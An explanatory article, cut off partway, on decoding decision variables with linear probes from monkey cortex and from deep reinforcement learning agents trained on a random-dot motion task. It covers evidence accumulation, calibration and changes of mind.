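# Reading decision variables from deep reinforcement learning agents

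## What is a decision variable, and how does a reinforcement learning agent make a choice?

In a theory of choice, a decision variable (DV) is the internal quantity that leads a decision maker to favour one option over another. Psychologists and statisticians used the idea to explain how an observer turns noisy information into a definite answer. Neuroscientists then looked for this quantity in the brain. By recording many neurons at once, they can now compute a running estimate of which option an animal favours before it moves. Researchers can run the same computation on an artificial neural network. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) did so in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, using agents that learned to judge noisy motion.

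### The motion task

In the random dot motion task, an observer watches a patch of flickering dots and reports whether they drift left or right. William Newsome trained monkeys to do it, using a stimulus that Anthony Movshon had developed. Each dot appears for a few milliseconds and then reappears, either at a random place or shifted a fixed distance in the direction of the trial. Coherence is the share of dots that shift together. The direction is obvious at 100% coherence, but at 0% there is no right answer, and the experimenter rewards a random half of the responses. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2026), a textbook chapter, compares the 0% display to dancing snowflakes and a low-coherence display to the same snow in a very slight wind. Following one dot does not help, because hardly any dot shifts twice in a row, so the observer has to pool motion across the patch and over time.

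Monkeys usually answer with a saccade, a fast eye movement to one of two targets, which offers little chance to see hesitation. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* (Albantakis and Deco, 2011) describes a version in which human volunteers answered by moving a handle. The dots vanished as soon as the handle left its starting point, yet on some trials the hand set off towards one target and turned to the other in mid-movement, an overt change of mind. This could happen after the dots had vanished because motion signals take time to travel through the brain, so the last few hundred milliseconds of dots had not yet affected the decision when the hand began to move.

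The evidence for the judgement comes from a region of visual cortex called MT, where most neurons fire more for one direction of motion than for the opposite one. The firing of the right-preferring neurons minus that of the left-preferring ones gives a noisy measure of rightward motion at that instant, which neuroscientists call momentary evidence. Newsome and colleagues showed that monkeys rely on this evidence. When they passed a weak current through a cluster of MT neurons that shared a preferred direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. The effect was largest when the motion was weak, and the current hardly mattered when the motion was strong.

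### Evidence accumulation, with numbers

A single instant of evidence is a poor guide. Observers do better when they watch for longer, and their sensitivity to weak motion grows roughly with the square root of viewing time, which is the rate to expect from someone who adds up or averages independent noisy samples. The standard theory therefore has the observer keep a running total and answer when the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. This is evidence accumulation. (Its main rival, extrema detection, has the observer wait for one sample strong enough to trigger a choice, with no adding up.)

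Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, work out how much each sample should count in a simpler problem. A bag holds a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the observer must say which coin it is. The weight of each toss is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result with the trick coin divided by its probability with the fair one. Heads therefore adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, and tails adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. The observer sums the weights and stops when the total passes a bound. For an error rate of 5%, the bounds are plus and minus log 19, about 2.94, so even if every toss lands heads, the total takes 17 tosses to pass the upper bound. For two hypotheses and independent samples, no other procedure reaches a given error rate with fewer samples on average.

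A motion trial works the same way, with bursts of dots in place of tosses. Suppose that the dots really move right, but weakly, and that each sample already stands in log units, positive for right and negative for left. The numbers here are invented:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
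| Running sum | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

Because of noise in the early samples, the sum is −1.4 after four samples, which means odds of about four to one for left. It crosses zero at the sixth sample. At the eleventh it passes 2.94, and the observer correctly answers "right". Someone who saw only the answer would not know that the observer had leaned left for the first half of the trial.

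*Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Kiani, 2013) sets out an accumulation model in which an observer who is cut off before reaching a bound answers according to the sign of the sum. If the dots on this trial had vanished after the fourth sample, the observer would therefore have answered "left". If the observer had instead been in a hurry and set the bounds at ±log 3 (about ±1.1), accepting errors on a quarter of trials, the sum would have passed −1.1 at the second sample, and the observer would have wrongly answered "left" at that point. Raising the bounds makes answers slower but more accurate, so the same mechanism accounts for both the choice and the time it takes.

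### The linear probe

The running sum is easy to follow in a table because the table's author made it up. In a brain or a network there is only the activity of many units, and an investigator has to estimate the favoured option from that. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from the activity. Neuroscientists call it a decoder. For a choice between right and left it has this form:

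DV(t) = log [ P(right | r) / P(left | r) ] = b₀ + Σ bᵢ rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, usually rescaled so that every unit has the same mean and spread, and r is the whole set of activities. The weight bᵢ measures how strongly that unit's activity is associated with a rightward choice, and b₀ is a constant. The investigator records the activity and final choice in many trials, then uses logistic regression to find the weights that make those choices most probable given the activity. With the weights fixed, the activity at each new moment yields one number, the decoded DV.

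A probe on two units might have b₀ = 0.2, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = −0.8. Early in a trial, the units' activities are −0.6 and 0.4, so the decoded DV is 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.32 = −1.02. Later, the activities are 1.0 and −0.5, so the DV is 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.1. The DV has changed from negative (left) to positive (right) before any response, which is a decoded change of mind.

The decoded DV is measured in log odds, and the formula P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−DV) converts it to a probability. A DV of 0 means left and right are equally likely. A DV of 1 means about 73% for right, 2 about 88%, 3 about 95% and 5 about 99.3%. A DV of −1 means 27% for right and 73% for left. On a graph of the DV, a move from 0 to 2 looks as large as a move from 3 to 5, but the first raises the predicted probability of right by 38 percentage points and the second by about 4.

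The probe can also be described geometrically. In a space with one axis per unit, the activity at any moment is a single point. The probe is a flat boundary through this space, with rightward choices mostly on one side and leftward ones on the other, and the decoded DV grows with the point's distance from the boundary. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, used this method to decode monkeys' choices from hundreds of simultaneously recorded units. They treated a crossing of the boundary as a candidate change of mind, since noise can also carry a point across.

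### One name, three things

Researchers use "decision variable" to mean a quantity in a theory, something inside a brain, or the output of a regression. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings without noting the change.

In the theory, the decision variable is what Gold and Shadlen call "a conceptual entity", the combination of evidence, prior expectation and value to which a decision rule applies. The theory leaves its exact form open. Any quantity that rises and falls with the likelihood ratio will produce the same choices if the threshold is rescaled to match. *Perceptual decision making* gives the example of an observer who might track the probability of each option, the logarithm of that probability, or the log odds between the options. All three lead to identical choices and reaction times, so behaviour alone cannot show which one a brain uses.

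The decision variable a system actually uses is the activity in its brain or network that fixes the choice and its timing. For eye-movement decisions, the leading candidate is activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey's cortex. Firing there climbs faster when the motion is stronger and reaches a common level about 70 milliseconds before an eye movement to the target that the neurons represent. Electrical stimulation distinguishes this signal from the evidence that feeds it. Gold and Shadlen report that stimulating MT, which supplies the evidence, had strong effects on both choices and reaction times, as if it added a little to every sample. Stimulating LIP had small effects on choice and modest effects on timing, as if it added to the sum only once. In the invented trial, adding 0.1 to each of eleven samples raises the sum by 1.1, whereas adding 0.1 once to the sum raises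 it by only 0.1.

Kiani and colleagues call the decoded DV the "model DV" and claim only that it estimates the monkey's internal DV. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and formed weighted sums of the activity in several different ways, all of which gave similar traces. They likewise concluded only that the traces approximate the quantity that controls the monkey's choice and reaction time.

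The decoded DV and the sum in the theory both come in log odds, but they need not be on the same scale, because the sum concerns whether the dots move right and the decoded DV concerns whether the observer will answer "right". On a 0% trial the dots have no direction, yet a probe may predict the answer very well. When the sum in the worked trial reaches log 19, the odds that the dots move right are 19 to 1, while the answer "right" is already almost certain. In practice, the sum is also less closely tied to the dots' direction than it is in the coin problem, because coherence varies from trial to trial and the observer does not know it. Shadlen and Kiani point out that the same sum then supports less certainty the longer it took to build up. A total that has stayed near zero for a long time probably came from weak motion.

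### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an input at each time step, takes an action, and sometimes gets a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal weights so that it collects more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network with several layers. It is not explicitly programmed to add up evidence. Wispinski and colleagues' agents received the dots as raw pixels and could choose left, wait or right at each step. They earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer while the dots were moving and 0 for a wrong answer.

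The actor is the part of the network that selects actions. It computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. These probabilities are the policy output. If the scores are 0 for left, 3 for wait and 1 for right, the policy output is about 4%, 84% and 11%, so the agent most likely waits. If the scores change to −1, 1 and 3 some steps later, right has a probability of about 87%, so the agent most likely answers by choosing right. During training, the agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, so it keeps trying different actions. In the tests after training, Wispinski and colleagues had it take the most probable action each time.

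Besides the actor, the agent has a critic, which outputs a single number, the value estimate. This is a prediction of the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that is thirty steps away is worth about 0.74 now, so waiting for better evidence lowers the value of the reward. Training uses the critic's predictions to adjust the actor. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6, the agent waits, and a helpful burst of dots raises the prediction to 0.8. The step went better than expected by 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6, or about 0.19, so the algorithm makes waiting in such a situation a little more probable. The algorithm here, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far one round of training can shift any action's probability. After training, the critic is not used to choose actions. Its output also doesn't indicate direction, since the value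 should be near 1 whether the agent is about to earn its reward by answering "left" or "right".

An agent that looked only at the current input could not keep a running total. The memory comes from a recurrent layer, which passes its activity on from one time step to the next. In these agents it consists of 128 units of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). Each unit holds a private store, the cell state c, and emits an output, the hidden state h, which the next layer receives and which also feeds back into the LSTM layer at the next step:

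c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

The update g is a number between −1 and 1 that the unit computes from the new input and the layer's previous hidden state. The gates f, i and o, all between 0 and 1, control how much of the previous cell state is kept, how much of the update is added, and how much of the cell state appears in the output. If f and i are very close to 1 and g equals the evidence samples in the table above, the cell state follows the table's bottom row. If f is 0.9, the unit loses a tenth of its cell state at every step, so old samples fade. The equations allow accumulation but do not guarantee it, so each agent needs to be checked to see whether training has found such a setting.

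The difference between the cell state and the hidden state matters when fitting a probe. The tanh function flattens large values, so a rise in the cell state from 2.5 to 3.2 moves the hidden state only from 0.987 to 0.997, even with the output gate o fully open. When o is near 0, the cell state could hold a strong preference that does not show in the hidden state.

### What could a probe add?

A monkey gives one answer per trial, and the experimenter has to infer everything before it from neurons, but an agent's policy output can be read at every step and already contains a preference between left and right. The log odds of right against left in the policy are the right score minus the left score. In the first softmax example above, the agent almost certainly waits, but the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so if it did answer at that moment, it would answer "right" with a probability of 73%.

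In the agents of Wispinski and colleagues, each score is a weighted sum of the activity of 64 units in the actor's last hidden layer, plus a constant. The difference between two scores therefore has the same form as the probe, b₀ + Σ bᵢ rᵢ(t). So the network contains its own linear readout, whose weights are learned through training on reward and determine what the agent does. The experimenter's probe gets its weights from a regression on past choices, and it reads the LSTM layer, which is separated from the actor's scores by two further layers of processing. Those layers may not use the LSTM activity in the way the probe does.

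A probe may still be useful, because it is the one measurement that can be made in the same way on a monkey and an agent, as a comparison between them requires. It may also detect a preference earlier or more clearly than the policy does, because while "wait" has nearly all the probability, the ratio between the tiny probabilities of left and right has almost no effect on behaviour, and training may not have shaped it well. But when the decoded DV changes sign and the policy's log odds do not, it would be rash to conclude that the agent has changed its mind, because its actions come from the policy.

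## How is a decision variable read from a brain, and what showed that the reading was right?

A probe returns a number at every moment of a trial, even when the animal has no preference. Investigators fit the probe to choices made at the end of trials, so accurate predictions at the end do not guarantee that its values mid-trial mean anything. To treat the decoded DV as a measure of a decision in progress, they have to check it before the animal has decided.

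### Recording and fitting

The recordings come from multielectrode arrays, small grids of electrodes implanted in the cortex to detect spikes, the electrical impulses of nearby neurons. Kiani and colleagues used one 96-electrode array in each of two monkeys, in the prearcuate gyrus, a part of the prefrontal cortex. They sorted the signals into 100 to 250 units per session, each either a single neuron or a small group of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. The monkeys watched the dots for 800 milliseconds, waited through a delay of varying length, and looked at one of two targets after a "go" cue.

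The researchers counted every unit's spikes in a 100-millisecond window, moved the window forward in 20-millisecond steps, and fitted new weights at each step. A regression with 200 inputs can easily fit noise, so they penalised large weights and tested each probe only on the tenth of trials left out of the fitting. In the last 100 milliseconds before the cue, the probe predicted the choice on 86% of trials. Probes on single units averaged 55.7%, where chance is 50%, and even the best unit of a session did worse than the whole population. One neuron's spiking varies so much from trial to trial that its preference usually shows only in an average over many trials, so following a single trial requires many units at once.

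Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, studied decisions that have no right answer. Two monkeys reached for one of two targets on a screen while steering around virtual barriers. On forced-choice trials, a barrier blocked one target. On free-choice trials, both were open and earned the same reward. Each monkey had one electrode array in the dorsal premotor cortex and one in the primary motor cortex, areas that prepare and produce reaches. Kaufman and colleagues compressed the recorded activity to 12 smoothed dimensions and fitted a linear boundary between leftward and rightward trials. Their readout is the signed distance from that boundary, not converted to log odds.

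They fitted the boundary to forced choices only, which gave them clean training data because, with one target blocked, there is only one reach to plan and the monkey has little reason to waver. They also used the same weights at every time point, so only a change in activity could change the decoded DV. With new weights for each moment, as in Kiani and colleagues' sliding window, the DV can change sign even when the activity stays the same. However, fixed weights decode poorly if the brain represents the same preference differently at different times.

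With the fixed weights, the decoder was right on 99% of forced choices in one monkey and 94% in the other at the last time point, 200 milliseconds before the movement. On free choices, which it had not been trained on, it was right on 96% and 88% in the larger datasets and on 80% in two smaller ones. Fitting a new boundary to the free choices did not improve accuracy, so a different neural code probably did not cause the drop. Kaufman and colleagues suspected that the monkeys sometimes changed their plan in the final 200 milliseconds, which the decoder did not cover.

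Both of these experiments computed the readout after the recording was over. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, computed it during the trial. Two monkeys judged moving dots and answered by reaching, while up to 192 electrodes recorded from the same two motor areas. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer counted the spikes on each channel in the last 50 milliseconds, rescaled the counts, multiplied them by weights fitted to earlier data, and summed the results. In one monkey, the same weights served for the first 14 sessions without refitting. Accuracy started near chance and reached 99% and 98% in the two monkeys by the end of the longest stimuli, within two percentage points of an equivalent decoder run afterwards. The system could react to the DV in less than 34 milliseconds, fast enough to end a trial based on the DV's most recent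 values.

### Stopping the decision early

The most direct check is an early-stop test, in which the experimenter ends the decision at a chosen moment and sees whether the animal's answer matches the DV decoded at that moment.

Kiani and colleagues could run this test because the delays varied. In seven of their fifteen sessions, for example, the delay lasted 323, 510, 698, 885 or 1,073 milliseconds, in random order. At 300 milliseconds the monkey could not know whether the cue was about to come or still most of a second away. Short and long trials were therefore alike up to that point, and the answers on the short trials showed what the monkey would probably have done if a long trial had ended early. They divided the trials into fifths by length of delay. Just before the cue, the probe correctly predicted the choice on 76% of trials with the shortest delays and 87% of those with the longest.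 The probe had separate weights for each fifth, but a single set for all delays gave similar results.

An accuracy of 76% is well above chance, but some changes of sign could still be decoding errors. Suppose that a probe is wrong 20% of the time and that its errors at two moments are independent. The two readings will then have opposite signs on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of trials, even if the monkey never changes its mind. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and some apparent errors may be changes of mind that came after the reading. Still, the calculation shows why Kiani and colleagues claimed only that the sign changes partly reflected the monkey's state. They could not run the test while the dots were moving, because every stimulus lasted the same 800 milliseconds.

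Kaufman and colleagues drew the delay before the cue from a continuous range between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. They grouped the trials into 60-millisecond bins according to when the delay ended and computed the accuracy for each bin. Accuracy levelled off about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the maze appeared. From then on, a reading in the middle of a long trial was about as trustworthy as one at the end.

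Random delays rarely end a trial at a moment when the DV is of particular interest, so Peixoto and colleagues used the DV itself to end the trial. They set virtual boundaries at equal distances above and below zero, from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5. When the DV reached a boundary after a minimum viewing time, the dots vanished and the monkey had to answer immediately. With the boundary at 3, for instance, they could collect many trials that stopped at a DV close to 3 or −3 and count how often the monkey chose the predicted side. This let them test strong preferences early in a trial as well as weak ones.

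### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the DV, but calibration also tests its size. If the DV is 3 when the dots vanish, the monkey should choose the predicted side about 95% of the time. If it does so only 80% of the time, the sign still predicts the choice well, but the DV overstates how settled the decision is.

Peixoto and colleagues sorted the boundary trials into six groups by the size of the DV and compared the observed choices with the logistic formula's predictions. The average difference was 1.7% in monkey H and 1.9% in monkey F. They obtained this match from no more than 100 milliseconds of activity. DVs from more than 100 milliseconds before the stop predicted the choice less well, and accuracy fell further the earlier the DV was taken, as one would expect if the preference was still changing.

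A probe that is well calibrated across all trials can be less so for a particular kind of trial. In these data, the relation between DV and choice differed modestly between strong and weak motion. The paper attributes this difference to the rate at which the DV was changing, which carried some information about the upcoming choice beyond the DV's current value.

A readout that merely copied the stimulus would also predict the choice on most trials, because strong rightward motion makes "right" a likely answer. To rule this out, Peixoto and colleagues fitted a series of regressions, each with one more input than the last. The first used only motion energy, a measure of the motion present in the dots on that trial, and predicted 74.5% of choices in monkey H and 71.5% in monkey F. Adding the average DV for the same coherence and viewing time raised accuracy by 2 to 3%. Adding the DV from the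 trial itself raised it by more than 10%, and the gain was substantial when the motion was weak. The single-trial DV alone was only 1 to 2.5% less accurate than all three inputs together. Most of the useful information was therefore in fluctuations that averaging over trials would have removed.

### When the planned reach is blocked

All the tests so far compare the decoded DV with a choice, but Kaufman and colleagues also compared their readout with reaction time. They used trials that began with both targets open, before a barrier moved and blocked one. The experimenters chose which side to block at random, so they should have blocked the target the monkey was planning to reach on about half of these trials. When the barrier moved in the middle of the delay, the readout did switch to the other side on about half the trials. By the last decoded moment, it matched the reach on 91% of trials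 in one monkey and 94% in the other.

On other trials the barrier moved around the time of the "go" cue. A monkey that had planned the blocked reach then had to make a new plan before moving, so its reaction time should have been longer. In monkey J, the median reaction time was 68 milliseconds longer on trials where the readout pointed to the blocked side when the barrier moved (p = 0.009). In monkey N, the difference was 24 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant.

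This test is valuable because the final choice cannot explain the result. In both groups, only one target was open, so the monkey's reach could not show which target it had planned at first, but the delay could. However, the effect was clear in only one of the two monkeys, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

Kaufman and colleagues also found slow responses that the readout did not explain. On some trials a second target became available late and the monkey ignored it, but was sometimes slow to start, as if it had briefly considered the new option. They expected the decoded choice to swing on these slow trials, but it did not. They concluded that the monkey had kept its plan and had hesitated to carry it out. A probe fitted to separate left from right can miss such a hesitation entirely, and a slow response alone does not show that an animal has changed its mind.

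### Overt changes of mind in people

Experimenters studied visible changes of mind to learn what hidden ones should look like. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) ran the experiment described earlier, in which people report the motion by moving a handle and sometimes turn mid-movement. Three volunteers each completed 1,500 test trials. Most of the turns corrected an error, and all three volunteers were more accurate at the end of the movement than at its start.

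The hand changed direction after the dots had vanished, which the delay in motion signals could explain. This was tested by measuring how the dots' motion on each trial fluctuated around its average. The earliest fluctuations tended to favour the side that the hand first set off towards. On trials with a change of mind, the fluctuations shortly before the movement tended to favour the other side. This effect of the late dots would not be expected if people had only reconsidered old evidence or corrected a slip of the hand.

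Their model keeps adding up evidence after the first decision. The decision changes if the sum reaches a second bound, on the opposite side of zero, before a deadline. In the invented trial from the previous section, the hurried observer answered "left" after two samples, when the sum was −1.2. If four more samples were already on their way and the second bound was +0.2, the sum would have moved to −0.9, −1.4, −0.6 and +0.3, and the hand would have turned right. With only three more, the sum would have ended at −0.6 and the hand would have carried on to the left.

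The model also explains why corrections were most frequent at intermediate coherence. To reverse a decision, the remaining evidence has to change the sum a lot in a short time, which weak motion seldom does. Very strong motion rarely leads to a wrong first decision, so there are few errors to correct.

Based on these and other behavioural results, Kiani and colleagues expected changes of mind in the decoded DV to be more frequent when the motion is weak or intermediate than when it is strong, and to correct errors more often than they create them. They also expected changes to become rarer as a trial goes on, because the monkey is increasingly likely to have committed to a choice.

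### Which changes of sign to count

The DV often hovers near zero early in a trial and crosses it many times, so an experimenter needs a rule to separate a change of mind from this jitter. Different studies use quite different rules.

| Study | What counted as a change of mind |
|---|---|
| Kiani and colleagues, during the delay | The DV has opposite signs at two successive test times, in most sessions about 90 or 190 ms apart |
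| Kiani and colleagues, during the dots | The sign holds for 150 ms before and after the crossing (75 ms in the analysis of timing) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | The readout is at some moment at least ten times as likely under leftward as under rightward forced choices, and at another moment the reverse |
| Peixoto and colleagues | The sign is stable for a minimum time and the DV moves by a minimum amount around the crossing; the stimulus lasts at least 250 ms |

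Kiani and colleagues chose a lenient rule for the delay to avoid missing real changes, and accepted that noise would produce some of the crossings. Stricter rules gave similar results. However, one result from the period when the dots were moving depended on the rule. With a window of 75 milliseconds, changes became rarer after about 300 milliseconds of viewing. Longer windows weakened or removed this decline, because a preference that must last longer before it counts is also detected later. They saw the same sensitivity in simulations and advised caution about this result.

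Kaufman and colleagues' rule requires a swing from strong evidence for one reach to strong evidence for the other. Almost all of their decoder's mistakes on forced choices fell just on the wrong side of the boundary, so an ordinary mistake would rarely satisfy the rule. They found such swings on 13% of free choices and 2% of forced ones. Nothing on the screen had changed in either case, and the monkeys had a real alternative only on the free trials.

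Some trials also made it possible to estimate how many real changes the rule missed. In these trials, one target was blocked at first and opened during the delay. If the monkey then reached for the newly opened target, it had presumably dropped its first plan. The rule detected a swing on only 40% of the trials in which the monkey switched, and on 5% of trials in which it kept to the original target. The rule therefore gave few false alarms but missed more than half of the likely changes, perhaps because many of them happened in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement.

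Later work on rats used similar explicit thresholds. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* counted a change only if the estimate of accumulated evidence stayed on one side of the decision threshold for at least 50 milliseconds before the crossing and on the other side for at least 50 milliseconds after it. The estimate also had to exceed 2 in size during that period. By this rule, changes were common in one brain area and rare in another. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* instead used a model of the rats' behaviour to predict when their judgement should change, then examined neurons around those times, allowing 100 milliseconds for the response. The firing rates followed the predicted changes. This test depends on the behavioural model being right, but not on a decoder's zero crossings.

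### Catching the change as it happens

Because Peixoto and colleagues read the DV in real time, they could end a trial just after an apparent change of mind. When a DV crossing met their rule, the dots vanished and the monkey answered. They collected 2,712 such trials, 985 from monkey H and 1,727 from monkey F.

These trials had the three expected properties. Changes of mind were less frequent at high coherence. Corrective changes outnumbered erroneous ones by 530 to 242 in monkey H and by 1,046 to 443 in monkey F. Changes were also more frequent early in the trial than late, apart from a rise between 250 and 400 milliseconds that came from the minimum viewing time. Beyond these three properties, the DV crossed zero earlier when the motion was stronger. Kiani and colleagues had found the same three properties during the delay, and had also found that trials with a change of mind were no more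 likely to end in a correct answer than other trials of the same difficulty and length. They suggested that changes happened mostly on trials that had started badly, so the corrections only made up for the bad start.

Peixoto and colleagues pointed out that the fitting had not favoured these patterns, since they had trained the decoder on final choices without any information about changes of mind. That is a fair point, but the same patterns might still arise in the readout without any change of mind.

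Calibration was worse on these trials than on ordinary ones. The average error rose from 1.9% to 3.8% in monkey F and from 1.7% to 9.3% in monkey H. Monkey H chose the side indicated by the DV less often than the DV implied. The paper suggests that its choice still depended partly on the path the DV had taken before the stop. If so, two trials could end at the same DV but have different odds of each choice, and a probe that reads only the current activity would miss part of the decision state.

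A trial can also be stopped only once, so the answer after the crossing tests only the second preference. The first is inferred from other trials that ended at the virtual boundaries. This inference seems reasonable for monkey F but is less secure for monkey H, because the relation between DV and choice was different on trials that contained a change.

The cause of the monkeys' changes of mind is also unclear. Peixoto and colleagues compared the slope of the DV at each crossing with the motion energy just before it, allowing 180 milliseconds for the signal to reach the motor areas. The motion energy did not explain the crossings within a given coherence and direction. In the human experiment, the late dots did favour the final choice on average. These findings need not conflict, since an influence can be visible in an average and still explain very little about single trials. But random bursts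 of motion evidently do not account for most of the decoded changes of mind. Those changes might come from fluctuations inside the monkey's decision process, lapses of attention, or noise in the recorded neurons that is unrelated to the decision.

### Adding a pulse of motion

In their last experiment, Peixoto and colleagues changed the evidence at a known value of the DV. When the DV reached a boundary of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in either direction, the computer added a 200-millisecond pulse of extra motion, to the left or right at random, and then ended the stimulus. The pulses were faint, at 2% coherence for monkey H and 4.5% for monkey F, so that the monkeys would not change how they used the dots. Measuring their effects took more than 39,000 pulse trials. On average, a pulse slightly shifted both the monkeys' choices and the decoded DV in the direction of its motion.

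If the brain added up evidence without limit, the same pulse should move the sum by the same amount whether the sum was large or small. In a model with an absorbing bound, evidence has no effect after the sum reaches the bound, because the decision is over. A pulse should therefore have a smaller average effect when the DV is high, because the decision is already over in more of those trials.

Pulses did have less effect at high DVs, but high DVs also tended to occur later in the trial, so the influence of time had to be separated from that of the DV. When the average effect for trials with the same coherence and a similar stimulus length was subtracted, the remaining effect still shrank as the DV grew. Among trials with similar DVs, pulses had less effect after longer viewing. The paper concludes that there is a bound, and that either it falls over time or an urgency signal has an equivalent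 effect. Neither models with a fixed bound nor models in which two options compete without a stopping rule predict the separate influence of time.

The results for the decoded DV are better evidence of a bound than the results for the choices. Even without a bound, the same shift in log odds affects choices less when the DV is high, so a smaller effect on choices at high DVs does not prove that there is a bound. The effect on the DV is measured in log odds, so it does not have this problem.

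The pulses changed what the monkey saw but did not directly manipulate its neurons. They therefore show that the decoded DV responds to new evidence in a way that depends on the state of the decision, but not that the recorded neurons cause the choice. Peixoto and colleagues describe their DV as "only a proxy for the actual decision state in the brain". They recorded a small number of neurons over short periods, and they thought it unlikely that the underlying mechanism was strictly linear. Their DV also includes any activity that predicts the choice, which in motor cortex may be preparation for the reach as well as accumulated evidence. Kaufman and colleagues left open whether the decision is made in the motor areas. If it is made elsewhere and passed on to them, the readout could still follow every change in the decision even though the recorded neurons do not make it.

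## What did the same readout find in a reinforcement learning agent?

Recordings from monkeys can show how they decide, but not why primates came to decide that way. Wispinski and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that these mechanisms arose because animals had to earn rewards from noisy information that arrives over time. They trained neural network agents under those conditions, without any animal data, and looked for four properties of primate decisions. The agents should answer faster and more accurately on easy trials, and their units should carry both momentary and accumulated evidence. A probe should detect changes of mind in the units' activity, and agents with a movable arm should sometimes change direction mid-reach.

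Wispinski and colleagues submitted the preprint on 18 January 2026 and promised to release videos, data and code on publication. Wispinski's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents*, contains an earlier version of the work, with some extra detail and one experiment, the stimulation of single units, that the preprint leaves out.

### From pixels to an action

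Each video frame is a 55-by-55-pixel image with only seven dots. At 3.2% coherence, the lowest nonzero level in training, about four in five frames therefore contain no coherent shift (0.968⁷ ≈ 0.80), so an agent that answers at once will often be guessing.

The display interleaves three sets of dots, as in many monkey experiments. A dot from the first frame reappears in the fourth, three pixels along if it is moving coherently. Half of the training trials used a simpler display in which dots moved one pixel per frame, but all the tests used the interleaved display.

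The network receives the latest four frames as a single block of 55 × 55 × 4 numbers. Four frames are just enough to show a dot before and after one interleaved shift. A convolutional layer slides 64 filters across this block, each a 5 × 5 × 4 set of learned weights. A filter can therefore respond strongly to a dot that appears at one place in the first frame and three pixels to the right in the fourth. The layer sets negative responses to zero and adds up each filter's responses over the whole image, leaving 64 numbers that reflect how much of each pattern the frames contain but not where.

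These 64 numbers enter the LSTM layer along with the agent's previous action, its previous reward, and signals indicating whether the task is on or off. The output of the 128 LSTM units passes through another layer of 128 units and then splits into two branches, the actor and the critic. Only the LSTM layer can hold information from more than four frames back.

Waiting earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. For answers given before the dots appear or after they vanish, the caption to the preprint's first figure lists a reward of −0.1, but the methods text lists +0.1. Wispinski has −0.1 in both places, so the plus sign is probably an error. Either way, the agent had a reason to wait for the dots, because even a blind guess during the motion earns 0.5 on average.

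### Training

Proximal policy optimization credits an action with the surprise δ at its own step (how much better the step went than the critic predicted) and with a shrinking share of the later surprises. With r for the reward and V for the critic's prediction:

δ(t) = r(t) + 0.99 V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + 0.94 δ(t+1) + 0.94² δ(t+2) + …

If the critic predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on three successive steps, and the agent waits twice and then answers correctly, the surprises are 0.09, 0.19 and 0.10. The first wait gets a credit of 0.36, the second 0.29 and the answer 0.10, so a reward at the end also reinforces the waits before it. Early in training, the algorithm gains nothing by raising an action's probability by more than a fifth in one round, for example from 0.50 to above 0.60. This margin shrinks to zero by the end of training.

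Wispinski and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, ten of each, from different random starting weights, or seeds. The first answered with a simulated eye movement and processed each frame once, at 60 frames per second. The second processed each frame three times, at 180 steps per second, which gives a finer-grained record of its activity. The third controlled an arm. They chose the training settings through an informal search. After training, they froze the weights and ran 500 test trials for each direction and coherence.

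They report that the 60 Hz and 180 Hz agents gave qualitatively similar results. However, the two kinds of agent faced slightly different problems. Both have a listed discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward half a second away is worth 0.74 of its full value to a 60 Hz agent and 0.40 to a 180 Hz agent. The 180 Hz agent therefore has more to gain from answering early. The probe results come from a 180 Hz agent.

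### Speed and accuracy

The 60 Hz eye-movement agents answered correctly on 93.3% of trials on average. Like monkeys, they were faster and more accurate when the motion was strong. They failed to answer on only 0.35% of trials. The accuracy figure presumably excludes the 0% coherence trials, because the best single agent in Wispinski's thesis reached 95.5%, which would not have been possible if it had had to guess on even a ninth of the trials.

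To test whether the agents used more than one sample of motion, Wispinski and colleagues built a model by hand. They gave it filters that exactly matched the leftward and rightward shifts and had it add up the difference between the filters' outputs for a fixed number of steps. It was right on 80.3% of trials with one step, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. All thirty agents beat the one-step figure, but so did agents that the team trained without a recurrent layer, which weakens the result as evidence of accumulation.

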